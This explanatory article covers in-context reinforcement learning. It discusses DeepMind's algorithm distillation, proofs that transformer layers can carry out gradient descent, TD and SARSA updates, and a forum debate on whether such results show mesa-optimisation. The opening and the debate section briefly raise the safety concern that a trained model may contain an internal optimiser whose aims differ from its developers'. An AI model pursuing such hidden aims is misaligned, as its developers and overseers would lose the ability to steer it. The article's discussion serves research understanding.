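# Simulated Learning in Generative Sequence Models: Can a Model That Imitates Agents Imitate a Learning Algorithm, and What Would That Show?

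## What does it mean for a sequence model to simulate an agent that learns?

A generative sequence model is a program trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word in a text, a move in a game or an action by a robot. It can also generate new sequences by sampling from its predictions, which is how the large language models behind chatbots write text. Such models often act much like the people or programs in their training data. In simulated learning, the model imitates an agent that is still improving with experience, while the model itself does not change. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a model that seemed to do this. Some readers took the result as a sign that trained models can contain optimisers of their own. That possibility worries AI safety researchers because the aims of such an optimiser may differ from the ones its developers trained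 for. Others doubted that the model had acquired a learning algorithm, or that it would matter much if it had.

### From prediction to simulation

At each step the model receives a sequence of past items, called its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next item. These probabilities depend on the context and on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large language model has billions of weights. Training compares each prediction with the item that actually came next and adjusts the weights to give that item a higher probability. After training the weights normally stay fixed, so only a change in the context can change the model's predictions.

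The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item that came next. Averaged over many cases, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. If an agent turns left seven times in ten, the best forecast gives left a probability of 70%, and a forecast of 100% does much worse.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes, acts and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a learning algorithm changes the policy based on experience. The observations, actions and rewards, in order, form a sequence that a model can train on. To put the trained model in the agent's place, we sample an action from its prediction, carry it out, and add the action, its reward and the next observation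 to the context before sampling again.

This loop turns a predictor into a simulator. As the pseudonymous writer janus puts it in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" The reference entry *Simulator Theory*, which lists janus's September 2022 essay "Simulators" as its first reading, describes large generative models as simulating a learned distribution "with various degrees of fidelity". A language model simulates the process behind the text, which one can take to be the people writing or the events they write about. The context determines what the model simulates. In an example from *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a prompt reports an asteroid strike and then begins an excerpt from the last public broadcast before it. The model samples from the likely worlds in which that broadcast exists.

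Simulating an agent is different from sharing its goal. A model trained to predict grandmasters' chess moves will probably blunder where grandmasters tend to blunder, whereas a program trained to win will look for the best move.

### An algorithm as a policy with a long history

None of this yet explains how something with fixed weights could learn. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, the DeepMind paper behind the dispute, supply a definition that does. They start from the remark that one can treat an agent's actions as a function of its past experience, whatever the agent's internal structure. They write that experience as a history,

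h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, o_t, a_t, r_t),

where o stands for an observation, a for an action, r for a reward, and the subscript counts the steps. An algorithm is then a policy that depends on a long history:

P : H ∪ O → Δ(A).

H is the set of histories, O the set of observations, A the set of actions, and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over actions. P takes the history so far and the agent's current observation, and returns a probability for each action. "Long" here means long enough to span the learner's updates, for instance several episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

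A learner is usually described as a policy plus a procedure that changes the policy after experience. The definition combines the two in a single function. For example, a program might store what it has learned in its own weights. Those weights depend on its history (and on some random numbers), so its next action does too, and one fixed function can describe its behaviour from start to finish. A sequence model has the right inputs and outputs to be that function, since it takes histories as context and outputs probabilities over actions. The model's weights encode P, which stays the same even as the behaviour changes with the growing history.

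Laskin and colleagues call this by its established name, in-context learning, and contrast it with in-weights learning, where the parameters change. They also distinguish learning from examples that someone has put in the prompt from learning by the model's own trial and error. Learning by trial and error in context is called in-context reinforcement learning, and it has become its own field. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without updating their parameters, by conditioning on material such as their own past actions and observations.

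The definition is broad enough to include a rule that reads a long history and gets worse with practice, as well as the rule "repeat the last action that was rewarded". A model with fixed weights can therefore be a learning algorithm almost by definition. The open questions are which algorithm a given model has and how well it works on tasks unlike those it was trained on. The model only conditions on what it has observed, but under this definition, doing so in the right way is learning.

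The assumption that the history contains everything that influenced the agent can fail. Several of DeepMind's source algorithms ran many copies of an agent in parallel, up to 100, and the researchers saved each copy's record separately. When copies share what they learn, one copy's record omits part of the reason it improved. A model trained on such records can at best predict an average over what the other copies may have found.

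### A learner on a two-armed machine

A learner faces a gambling machine with two arms, A and B, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the learner does not know. Thompson sampling is a standard rule for such problems. For each arm, the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible payout rates. Before each pull, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the higher draw. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so the learner still sometimes draws a higher rate for it and explores by pulling it.

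Suppose the learner begins with uniform priors: it treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It has pulled A three times, with two wins, and B twice, with none. After w wins and l losses, Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into the distribution Beta(w + 1, l + 1), whose density at a rate x is proportional to x^w (1 − x)^l. For A that is Beta(3, 2), and for B it is Beta(1, 3). A draw from B's distribution falls below a given rate a with probability 1 − (1 − a)³. Averaging this over A's distribution gives the probability that the learner picks A:

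1 − E[(1 − a)³] = 1 − (2·3·4)/(5·6·7) = 31/35, or about 89%.

The learner pulls A again and loses. A's distribution becomes Beta(3, 3), B's stays as it was, and the probability of picking A falls to

1 − (3·4·5)/(6·7·8) = 23/28, or about 82%.

Had the pull won, the figure would have risen to 13/14, about 93%.

Suppose a sequence model takes the learner's place and behaves the same way. It gives A a probability of 89% with the five results in its context, and 82% once the sixth is added. The learner revised its stored distribution for A between the two pulls, but the only change for the model was that its context grew by one pull. Training could lead a model to these probabilities even though the records show only which arm the learner pulled, never the figure 31/35 (about 89%). This is because, across many records with this same history, a forecast of 89% for A has an average penalty of 0.36,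 compared with 0.54 for a forecast of 99% and 0.69 for an even split.

A short context stops the model from matching a Thompson sampler that remembers every result. Suppose A gives two wins and then a loss, B then gives two losses, and the context holds only the last three results. A Thompson sampler that knew only those three would pick A with probability 60%. The two wins have dropped out of the context, and a model with fixed weights has nowhere else to store them.

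It also matters that the records come from a learner. Suppose the training data came instead from experts who know from the start which arm is better and pull only that one, with half pulling A and half pulling B. A model of these records would begin at 50% for each arm. If its first draw were B, every record matching its context would continue with B, so the model would keep pulling B however often it lost. It would be treating its own random draw as evidence of what an expert knew. The Thompson sampler chooses using only its history, so its actions add no further evidence about which arm is better.

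Different training can produce the same action probabilities. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the optimal action in bandit problems, such as the two-armed machine, and in larger decision problems. For the machine above, the ideal forecast after five pulls gives arm A a probability of being optimal equal to the probability that A pays better than B. If payout rates in the training tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the choice of past pulls reveals nothing more about them, that probability is again 31/35. Drawing actions from this forecast is Thompson sampling, although no Thompson sampler supplied any data. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell which training the model had received.

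### Four grades of fidelity

"The model simulates the learner" can therefore mean several things, and people who disagree about a result often have different ones in mind. In rising order of strictness:

1. **Same final behaviour.** After enough experience the model acts as the original acts at the end of its learning. On the two-armed machine, both finish by pulling the better arm.
2. **Same learning curve.** The model's reward also rises at the same pace, with the same early failures.
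3. **Same choice at each step.** Given the same history, the model assigns the same probabilities to the actions: 31/35, then 23/28 after the loss.
4. **Same update rule inside.** The model reaches those probabilities by the original's own procedure, which for the Thompson sampler means keeping a distribution for each arm and revising it with each result.

A model that meets one of these standards also meets the less strict ones, but not necessarily the stricter ones. A rule that tries each arm a hundred times and then keeps the better one usually settles on the same arm as the Thompson sampler, but it chooses much less efficiently early on. Two learners can also have the same average learning curve and still make different choices. If they are identical except that one always tries A first and the other always tries B first, their average curves match on a set of tasks that favours neither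 arm, even though their first pulls always differ.

A model can match the Thompson sampler's choices without following the same procedure. Each pull has four possible outcomes (a win or a loss, on A or on B), so there are 1,365 possible records of up to five pulls. A table listing the right probability for each record would reproduce the sampler's choices without updating anything. For records of up to a hundred pulls, the number of entries would be 61 digits long, which is more than any network could store. Close agreement over long histories therefore rules out pure memorisation, but the model could still be computing the probabilities in many different ways.

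Fidelity is also separate from skill. Laskin and colleagues found that their model learned from less experience than the algorithm that had produced its training data, although the algorithm's final performance was slightly better. Judged by its learning curve, the model was an inexact copy of the algorithm, but the differences were mostly improvements.

Sometimes the context does not show which kind of agent the model is simulating. Suppose half the training records come from Thompson samplers and half from agents that choose at random, and the record so far fits both equally well. The right forecast for A after the five pulls is then about 69%, which is neither agent's probability of choosing A. As the context comes to include more choices, they favour one kind of agent, and the forecasts move towards that agent's probabilities. The same uncertainty arises constantly for a language model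 trained on the writing of millions of people.

### The argument that simulated learning is unsurprising

Internal optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation in the safety literature, is optimisation that a trained model carries out as it runs, by searching for or improving actions, plans or estimates according to some objective. It differs from training, which optimises the model's weights to reduce its prediction penalty. Definitions of internal optimisation vary, and whether a simulated learner counts depends partly on which definition is used.

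Soon after DeepMind's paper appeared, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, argued that the paper's models had probably learned a simple trick for a narrow family of tasks. A commenter under the post was unimpressed for another reason: even if the models had learned good reinforcement learning algorithms, this would have been little cause to change one's mind. Set out in steps, with the fourth, which the comment leaves unspoken, filled in, the argument runs:

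1. Generative models are passable simulators of agents that carry out tasks.
2. Some of those tasks require something that one might call optimisation.
3. So a low-fidelity reinforcement learning algorithm is not beyond what such models can simulate.
4. An observation that one already had reason to expect is weak evidence.
5. So seeing a model simulate such an algorithm should change beliefs about internal optimisation little, in either direction.

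The post and the comment make independent points. An experiment showing that the models had learned a general algorithm would answer the post but not the comment.

The first premise is empirical, and how "passable" an imitation is varies a good deal with the kind of agent and task. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2026) reviewed work that uses language models as the agents in simulated societies. Validation means establishing that a simulation is a sound guide to what it is meant to represent, which is necessary because a fluent imitation of a person can still be a poor guide to what that person would do.

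The second premise is partly empirical and partly conceptual. The agents in training data do plan routes, win games and correct their errors. Whether all of this counts as optimisation depends on how the term is defined, and the comment's wording is imprecise on this point.

The third step follows from the first two only if skill at simulating agents of steady ability carries over to agents whose ability changes as the record goes on. The history-based definition of an algorithm makes this plausible, because it treats a policy and a learning algorithm as the same kind of function, differing only in how much of the past they depend on. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network can use that much of the past. The strength of the claim also depends on what "low-fidelity" means. It is modest if a roughly rising learning curve is enough, but far stronger if the simulated learner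 has to cope with unfamiliar tasks as the original would. As late as January 2026, Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026) wrote in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* that current methods either cannot improve beyond their training distribution or need near-optimal data. That is compatible with the comment, which required only a rough copy.

The fourth premise is a conceptual claim about evidence in general. It needs care because the weight of an observation depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under its rival, not on how surprising it was. The conclusion needs the same care, and it concerns only how much a belief should change, leaving open how strong the belief should be. Someone who holds that a model can simulate optimisation only by performing it could accept every step, and would already have been confident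 of internal optimisation before DeepMind ran its experiment.

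## Can a transformer represent a learning algorithm at all?

Even if a learning algorithm can be written as a fixed function of the history, that function may be too large, or take too many steps, for a real network to compute. In one sense the answer is yes, because the universal approximation theorem shows that a wide enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser et al., 2024) points out that the theorem concerns only inputs and outputs. It doesn't specify how the network computes its outputs or how many layers it needs, and a network that merely stored a table of answers would satisfy it. A more informative kind of proof gives explicit weights for a transformer of a stated size and shows that its layers carry out the steps of a known algorithm.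 Such proofs now exist for fitting a line to data, estimating future reward, choosing among actions and improving a policy.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

A transformer represents each item in its context by a vector, the activations at that position. An attention layer lets the positions exchange information. Learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can draw on. It then multiplies each value by the corresponding dot product and adds the sum of the results to the position's own vector. Standard transformers pass the dot products through a function called softmax before multiplying, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention skips the softmax, and most of the proofs use it because it leaves only sums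 of products to analyse.

Gradient descent is the procedure behind most neural network training: it repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Consider the simplest possible learner, which predicts y = wx and has a single weight w. It has two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 3), and its error is half the sum of the squared differences between wx and y. One step of size 0.1 is then

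w ← w + 0.1 × Σ (y_i − w x_i) x_i.

Starting from w = 0, the step gives w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 3×2) = 0.8. For a new input x = 3, the learner now predicts 2.4.

A linear attention layer can produce the same number without computing w. Let each example's key be its x and its value be its y, and let the new input 3 be the query. With a scale factor of 0.1, the attention sum is

0.1 × (2 × (1×3) + 3 × (2×3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 18) = 2.4.

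The two calculations differ only in their order. Gradient descent adds up the examples and then multiplies by the new input, whereas attention multiplies each example by the new input and then adds. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version, with any number of inputs and outputs and any starting weights. (They average the error over the N examples, so the 0.1 here is their step size divided by N.)

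Their layer also updates the examples, which makes it possible to stack layers. It subtracts from each y the part that the new weight already accounts for, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1.2) and (2, 3) becomes (2, 1.4). A second layer with the same weights adds 0.1 × (1.2×3 + 1.4×6) = 1.2 to the prediction, which brings it to 3.6. A second step of gradient descent moves w from 0.8 to 1.2 and also predicts 3.6. The best-fitting weight is 1.6, and in this example each layer halves the remaining distance to it. The leftover errors carry the same information as w, which no activation holds directly.

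So a transformer with K such layers can take K steps of gradient descent on the data in its context. To test whether training produces anything like this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem had ten examples with ten input features each, generated by a random linear rule without noise, and the layer had to predict the output for one further input. Training penalised wrong predictions but did not specify a method for making them.

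On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer had the same average error as one gradient step with a well-tuned step size, and the two made almost the same predictions. Different computations can give similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. They first corrected for differences in scale that don't affect the output, such as doubling one of the layer's matrices and halving another. The two sets of weights then visibly matched, and a layer built from their average performed as well as either.

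The trained layer also shared gradient descent's failures. If we double every number in the two-point example, to (2, 4) and (4, 6), the best weight is still 1.6, but one step from zero with a step size of 0.1 now lands on 3.2, as far above the best weight as zero is below it. When the researchers drew inputs from a wider range than in training, gradient descent got worse for this sort of reason, and so did the trained layer. I think this is stronger evidence than good predictions within the training range, where many procedures would do well.

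The deeper trained transformers, with two or five layers, beat the same number of ordinary gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent called GD++ describes them well. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which speeds up later steps. The five-layer model's predictions agreed almost perfectly with GD++, but averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the error. The evidence that it follows the same procedure internally is therefore weaker than for the single-layer model.

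Ordinary transformers differ from the construction in two ways. First, they use softmax. A single softmax attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) could not match a gradient step, although two heads whose distortions partly cancel came much closer. Second, the construction needs each x to be in the same vector as its y, whereas related items in text usually occupy separate positions. Given the x's and y's alternately, a two-layer model with softmax in its first layer appeared to join the pairs first and then matched one gradient step, but training it took about ten times as long.

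### Estimating future reward

In regression, each example comes with its correct answer. A reinforcement learner has only rewards, which may arrive long after the actions that earned them. A common first task is policy evaluation: estimating how much reward a fixed policy will collect from each state onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. This quantity is the state's value. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates it by using the learner's own guess about the next state as part of the target. If φ(S) is a vector of features describing state S, and w·φ(S) is its estimated value, then after a move from S to S′ with reward R the update is

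w ← w + α [R + γ w·φ(S′) − w·φ(S)] φ(S).

The term in square brackets is the TD error, and α is the step size. The update resembles a gradient step but is not one, because it ignores the effect of w on the target.

Wang and colleagues gave explicit weights that make an L-layer linear transformer perform exactly L of these updates, starting from w = 0 and averaging each update over all the moves in the context. Each position in the prompt holds the features of one state, the discounted features of the next state and the reward between them. The mechanism is close to the one for regression. The slot that starts with the reward comes to hold the TD error, and each layer revises it.

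The number of layers then determines how many steps back a reward can affect the value estimates. Suppose a learner with a separate feature for each state passes through states A, B and C in turn and receives a single reward on leaving C. The first layer gives a positive value to C only, because every estimate is still zero and only the move out of C brought a reward. The second layer passes some of C's value back to B, and the third passes some of B's value back to A. A two-layer version of this construction would value A at zero however many times the context showed the whole sequence.

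The researchers then trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated evaluation tasks. They trained it using TD itself, with good value estimates as the only objective. The learned matrices closely matched the construction up to scale. This match is stronger evidence because the same network could have implemented other algorithms. The researchers also gave weights for the residual gradient method, which, unlike TD, accounts for the effect of w on the target, but training did not produce those weights. The match depended on varied training tasks, and this variety strongly affects what kind of learner training produces.

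### Choosing actions and planning

Policy evaluation never changes what the agent does. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) constructed transformers that also choose actions. They began with linear bandits, which generalise the two-armed machine. Each arm has a list of d features, and its average payout is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. LinUCB, a standard algorithm, estimates the weights by regression, adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payout in proportion to the uncertainty about it, and picks the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling works as it does on the two-armed machine, but draws a set of weights instead of payout rates.

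Both algorithms require a regression after every round, which a transformer can perform by gradient descent across its layers. Plain gradient descent would need many layers, so Lin and colleagues used an accelerated version. The number of layers in their construction grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. At 10,000 rounds, that means about 100 layers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling also requires a matrix square root to give its random draw the right spread, and they showed that transformer layers can approximate it.

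For problems with several states, Lin and colleagues used UCB-VI, which estimates from past experience how likely each action is to lead to each state, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and plans backwards from the end of an episode to its start. Their transformer uses 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, so a 20-step episode takes 48. The number of episodes affects the network's width but not its depth. With S states, A actions and K episodes, the number of activations at each position grows in proportion to HS²A, and the hidden part of each feed-forward layer (which processes every position separately) grows in proportion to K²HS²A. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 100 episodes, these sizes are 8,000 and 80 million, up to constant factors. They are sufficient, but Lin and colleagues did not prove that a smaller network would fail.

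In these constructions, the transformer's action probabilities can be made arbitrarily close to those of slightly smoothed LinUCB, and they exactly equal those of smoothed UCB-VI. This meets the standard of making the same choice at each step. The transformers constructed in the proofs also follow recognisable procedures rather than using a lookup table.

Lin and colleagues went on to ask how well a transformer would imitate a source algorithm after training on n of its learning histories. For algorithm distillation, they bounded the difference in total expected reward over T rounds by

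c T² [√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε],

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant, N measures how many distinguishable algorithms the network could represent, and ε measures how far the best of them falls short of the source. The more flexible the network, the more data it needs. The bound is loose. For LinUCB, log N can grow as fast as T^3.5, so for the data term to shrink to the order of √T, n has to grow roughly as T^6.5. At T = 100 that is about ten trillion histories, before allowing for the number of arms or features. Real training may need far fewer, since the result is a worst-case guarantee.

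The same framework covers Lee and colleagues' training on optimal actions. The guarantee always assumes that training finds the weights that best fit the data, which nobody can promise for a deep network. Wang and colleagues object that the constructions are overly complicated and that no evidence shows any form of training would produce them.

### A layer that improves a policy

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, combined a much simpler construction with a partial answer to that objection. Their main case is SARSA, an algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state as w·φ(s, a), usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and updates the estimates from what happens. Over n steps the update is

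w_new = w + (α/n) Σ_i [r_{i+1} + γ w·φ(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) − w·φ(s_i, a_i)] φ(s_i, a_i).

Better estimates lead to better actions, so repeating the update improves the policy, which evaluation alone would leave unchanged.

They prove that for any step size α > 0 there are weights with which a single head of linear attention outputs exactly w_new. The prompt has one column for each step, with the features φ(s_i, a_i), the discounted features of the next state and action, and the reward. A final column contains the number 1 and the learner's current weights w. The attention matrices turn that final column into the list (−w, w, 1), whose dot product with a step's column is the TD error for that step. The layer multiplies each error by the step's features, averages the results, scales the average by α and adds it to w.

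For example, suppose there is one feature and one step, with w = 0.5, a current feature of 1, a next feature of 2, a reward of 1, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2. The discounted next feature is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the column for the step is (1, 1, 1). Its dot product with (−0.5, 0.5, 1) gives a TD error of 1, so the layer outputs 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.7.

A second theorem covers actor-critic learning, in which one set of weights (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) determines the policy. A single layer can update both, but the prompt must already contain the score, which measures how a change in the actor's weights would alter the probability of each action taken. When Liang and Lai replaced the scores with raw features, the trained layer no longer recovered the exact actor update. Part of the learning algorithm is therefore computed before the transformer receives its input.

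Liang and Lai's convergence result concerns training by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One attention matrix can be scaled up and the other down without any effect, so the correct weights form a curve instead of a single point. If the training tasks are varied enough in a precise sense, and the weights start close enough to that curve, gradient flow converges to a point on it and the training error falls exponentially. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. The guarantee is local and does not cover training from an arbitrary start.

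Liang and Lai trained the layer on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. Training began with small random values in the parts of the matrices that matter, with the rest set to zero, and the trained matrices matched the predicted structure. They then ran the frozen layer on 100 new random tasks, feeding its output back in as the next w. The rewards rose quickly from near the level of random play and closely tracked those of the real SARSA and actor-critic algorithms. Both the layer and the algorithm it copied stopped somewhat short of the best possible policy, which Liang and Lai attribute to the limits of a linear value estimate. The SARSA layer also found the shortest safe path on a cliff-walking task unlike the training tasks, and matched the original algorithm's result to two decimal places.

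The transformer closely imitates an update rule, but it is only part of the learner. The prompt supplies the current weights, and a separate program uses the new weights to choose actions, gathers the next 20 steps of experience, builds another prompt and runs the layer again. The training target is also w_new, computed by the real algorithm, whereas a model trained by algorithm distillation has only actions as targets. During training, the loop continued from the real algorithm's weights, so the layer's errors did not accumulate until the tests. If an algorithm is defined as a policy with a long history, the layer and the surrounding program together compute the function from history to action.

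### What limits the learner that fits

The number of layers limits how many updates a model can make in one pass when each update depends on the last. Attention at each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A longer history adds positions but no layers, so a 48-layer network has 48 rounds of attention whether its context holds a hundred actions or a million. If the source algorithm updated its weights 10,000 times in sequence, the network doesn't have a layer for every update.

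Some algorithms do not need extra depth for each update. The Thompson sampler on the two-armed machine revises its beliefs after every pull, but those beliefs depend only on the total wins and losses on each arm. Attention can compute these totals over the whole context at once, so a thousand revisions need no more depth than ten. Accelerated methods also save depth, by making more progress per layer. The depth limit is most severe when each update depends on the last in a way that totals like these cannot capture, as when a learner's early choices shape a large neural network that affects everything it learns afterwards.

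The number of activations limits the size of the learner. Liang and Lai's SARSA layer needs 3d + 2 activations per position to update d weights, so their learner with 36 weights needed 110. A learner with a million weights would need about three million activations per position, and each attention matrix would have about nine trillion entries. A more compact layout might spread the learner's weights over many positions, but the activations would still have to hold all the information. The regression construction keeps track of the leftover errors instead of storing w, so it needs only one more activation than there are inputs (for a single output), but every example has to remain in the context.

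The context limits what the learner can remember, as the three-result window did on the two-armed machine. Liang and Lai's learner can work with a window of 20 steps because w carries forward the effect of earlier experience. However, it cannot reinterpret an event that it has already absorbed into w.

A model that can store results is also less limited by its depth. In the two-point regression, a one-layer model predicts 2.4 at x = 3 after one pass. If it can output the leftover errors, 1.2 and 1.4, and receive them as input along with its running prediction, a second pass gives 3.6 and a third gives 4.2, matching a three-layer model. Von Oswald and colleagues tried something similar by applying their trained layer repeatedly. At full strength, it soon diverged, as did gradient descent, because both had step sizes tuned for a single step. With each update cut to three quarters of its size,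 the error of both fell steadily over 50 rounds.

A language model that writes out intermediate steps can use the same device. Each new word or digit becomes part of the context, and the next pass through the layers can build on it, so the number of dependent updates can grow with the length of the text. But the model has to express its results in text, which limits their precision and takes up space. Writing 36 weights to three digits each takes more than a hundred digits per update. The actions in an ordinary learning history are a much poorer substitute for written steps, because a choice between two arms conveys at most one bit of what the model computed.

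Wang and colleagues added a blank row to the prompt where the network could store intermediate quantities, so that it could track an average reward alongside the value estimates. The row gives the network room for a second running estimate within a single pass, but no additional layers in which to update it.

### From possible weights to trained weights

In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes which functions a network can represent from which solutions training reaches. The constructions show that transformers can represent several learning algorithms. The evidence about which solutions training reaches is strongest for single layers or small stacks of linear attention, with inputs that researchers arranged to suit the algorithm.

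Wang and colleagues proved that a one-layer model has a set of weights in which the average training update keeps the model once it is there. They did not prove that training reaches this set. By their formulas, the set also includes weights that perform one step of the residual gradient method instead of TD. The theorem therefore cannot explain why training produced TD rather than the residual gradient method in the experiments.

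Liang and Lai's result comes closer because it shows convergence under stated conditions, but their training supplied the correct update at every step. A model trained on learning histories receives only the actions that followed from the source algorithm's updates. It could predict those actions by carrying out the source algorithm, by carrying out a different algorithm that makes similar choices, or by identifying which of a few familiar tasks it faces and reproducing how learners usually behave on that task. The same network may be able to implement any of these, and the existence proofs give no reason to expect training to produce the first.

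## What happens when a model is trained on records of reinforcement learning?

Laskin and colleagues trained transformers to predict only the actions in the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents, a method they called algorithm distillation. The proofs leave open what this kind of training produces. The trained models improved at new tasks by trial and error while their weights stayed fixed. It is less clear what they had learned, because the tasks were so simple that a much cruder rule than reinforcement learning might have produced the same improvement.

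### How algorithm distillation works

The method starts with a source algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learning program that stores what it learns in the weights of its own network. The researchers started this program afresh on each of many tasks, trained it until it performed well, and saved every observation, action and reward along the way. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions in these histories. Its loss, the total penalty that training reduces, was

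L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t^(n) | h_{t−1}^(n), o_t^(n)).

Here θ denotes the transformer's weights, n indexes the histories and t indexes the steps. Each term is the standard log loss on the model's prediction of one of the agent's actions. Reward appears in the formula only as part of the history, so the model can use past rewards to predict the next action but is not trained directly to earn more reward.

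Laskin and colleagues expected a model trained on records of reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error, because the agents in the records keep improving. To predict an agent's next action accurately, the model has to infer the agent's current policy from the context and how experience will improve it. Earlier sequence models trained on games and other control tasks, including DeepMind's Gato, did not improve by trial and error. Laskin and colleagues attributed this to training data from agents that had already finished learning, or to contexts too short to show any improvement.

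Whole histories were too long for a transformer, whose computation grows with the square of the context length. Each training example was therefore a window of consecutive steps, cut at random from one history and long enough to cover several episodes. Some windows came from early in an agent's training, when it performed poorly, and others from its final episodes, when it performed well, but no labels distinguished them. The researchers also hid 30% of the input items at random (50% in the hardest room) to reduce overfitting.

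The model started each test on a chosen task with frozen weights and an empty context. It then filled the context with its own actions and their results. Once the context was full, each new step pushed out the oldest one. The published results average 100 runs, 20 for each of five separately trained networks. The networks for the navigation tasks were small, with four layers and 64 activations at each position.

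### The tasks

The simplest task was a gambling machine with ten arms and 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), a simpler relative of LinUCB that scores each arm by its average payout plus a bonus, which is larger for arms it has tried less. The odd-numbered arms were the favoured ones 95% of the time in training, but the even-numbered arms were in the test.

In Dark Room, an agent starts each episode at the centre of a 9×9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is, and it observes only its own coordinates. Each visit to the goal brings a reward of 1. Each task fixes the goal in one square across episodes, so there are 81 possible tasks. A harder version has a 17×17 grid and gives the reward only once.

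In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key in the 9×9 grid, for a reward of 1, and then an invisible door, for another 1. Each episode lasts 50 steps and starts from a random square. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 squares, so there are 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training.

Watermaze is a three-dimensional task, based on a classic test of spatial memory, in which the agent has 50 steps to find a hidden platform. The agent receives small colour images from its own viewpoint rather than coordinates, and coloured patterns on the walls serve as landmarks. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of possible tasks is unlimited.

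For the dark rooms, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C, an actor-critic algorithm run with 100 parallel copies of the agent. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from DQN, which learns the value of each action, with 16 parallel copies.

### What the trained models did

In every navigation task, the model's reward rose from episode to episode. In Key-to-Door, the reward came close to the maximum, although most of the test tasks were new. On the ten-armed machine, the model learned well under the training conditions and did nearly as well as UCB after the switch to even arms.

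The learning in the records evidently mattered. When the researchers trained the same kind of network, with equally long contexts, on records of experts only, its performance stayed flat or got worse in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where a random start sometimes put the agent next to the key.

The researchers also compared their model with RL², a method that trains a network with memory directly to earn reward over several episodes. They trained RL² for a billion steps and used its final score as an approximate ceiling. Algorithm distillation matched that score in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze, without acting in any environment during its own training. On the switched ten-armed machine, it did better than RL².

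In another test, each model started with part of the source's record on a Dark Room test task in its context, taken from early, middle or late in the source's training. The model trained on experts mostly kept playing at the level of that record, while the model trained on learning histories improved until its play was nearly optimal. It reached that level faster when the record was better.

The model also needed a long enough context to improve. Versions with windows about one episode long began to improve, but near-optimal learning required windows of two to four episodes. The paper's text says this test used Dark Room, while the caption to its results says Dark Key-to-Door. The caption is probably right, because Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, give the required context as 200 steps, which is four episodes of Dark Key-to-Door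 but ten of Dark Room.

The best context length depends on the task. Beaussant and Mounsif trained models on learning histories from simulated robots, mostly using Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows only in proportion to the context length. On a simple reaching task, a shorter context made learning more efficient. A two-legged runner that had to discover its target speed learned effectively only when the context covered an entire thinned-out history.

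When the context holds only a few episodes and a test runs for 1,000, almost all of the model's experience has dropped out of it by the end. What the model has learned survives only because its recent behaviour reflects it. For example, if the agent went to the goal in the last three episodes, the context still contains a record of where the goal is.

### Why the copy learned faster than its source

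The trained model needed far fewer steps to learn a task than A3C or DQN. Most of this gain came from the separate records that the researchers kept for each parallel copy of an agent. Suppose 100 copies pool what they learn and need 100,000 episodes between them to master a task. Each copy's record is then only 1,000 episodes long, but it covers the whole progression from incompetence to mastery. A model that reproduced one of these records exactly would take 1,000 episodes, and would seem 100 times as efficient as the algorithm that generated the record.

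To test whether parallel copies fully explained the faster learning, the researchers ran A3C with a single agent on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 per task. The model trained on these shortened histories again learned much faster than its source.

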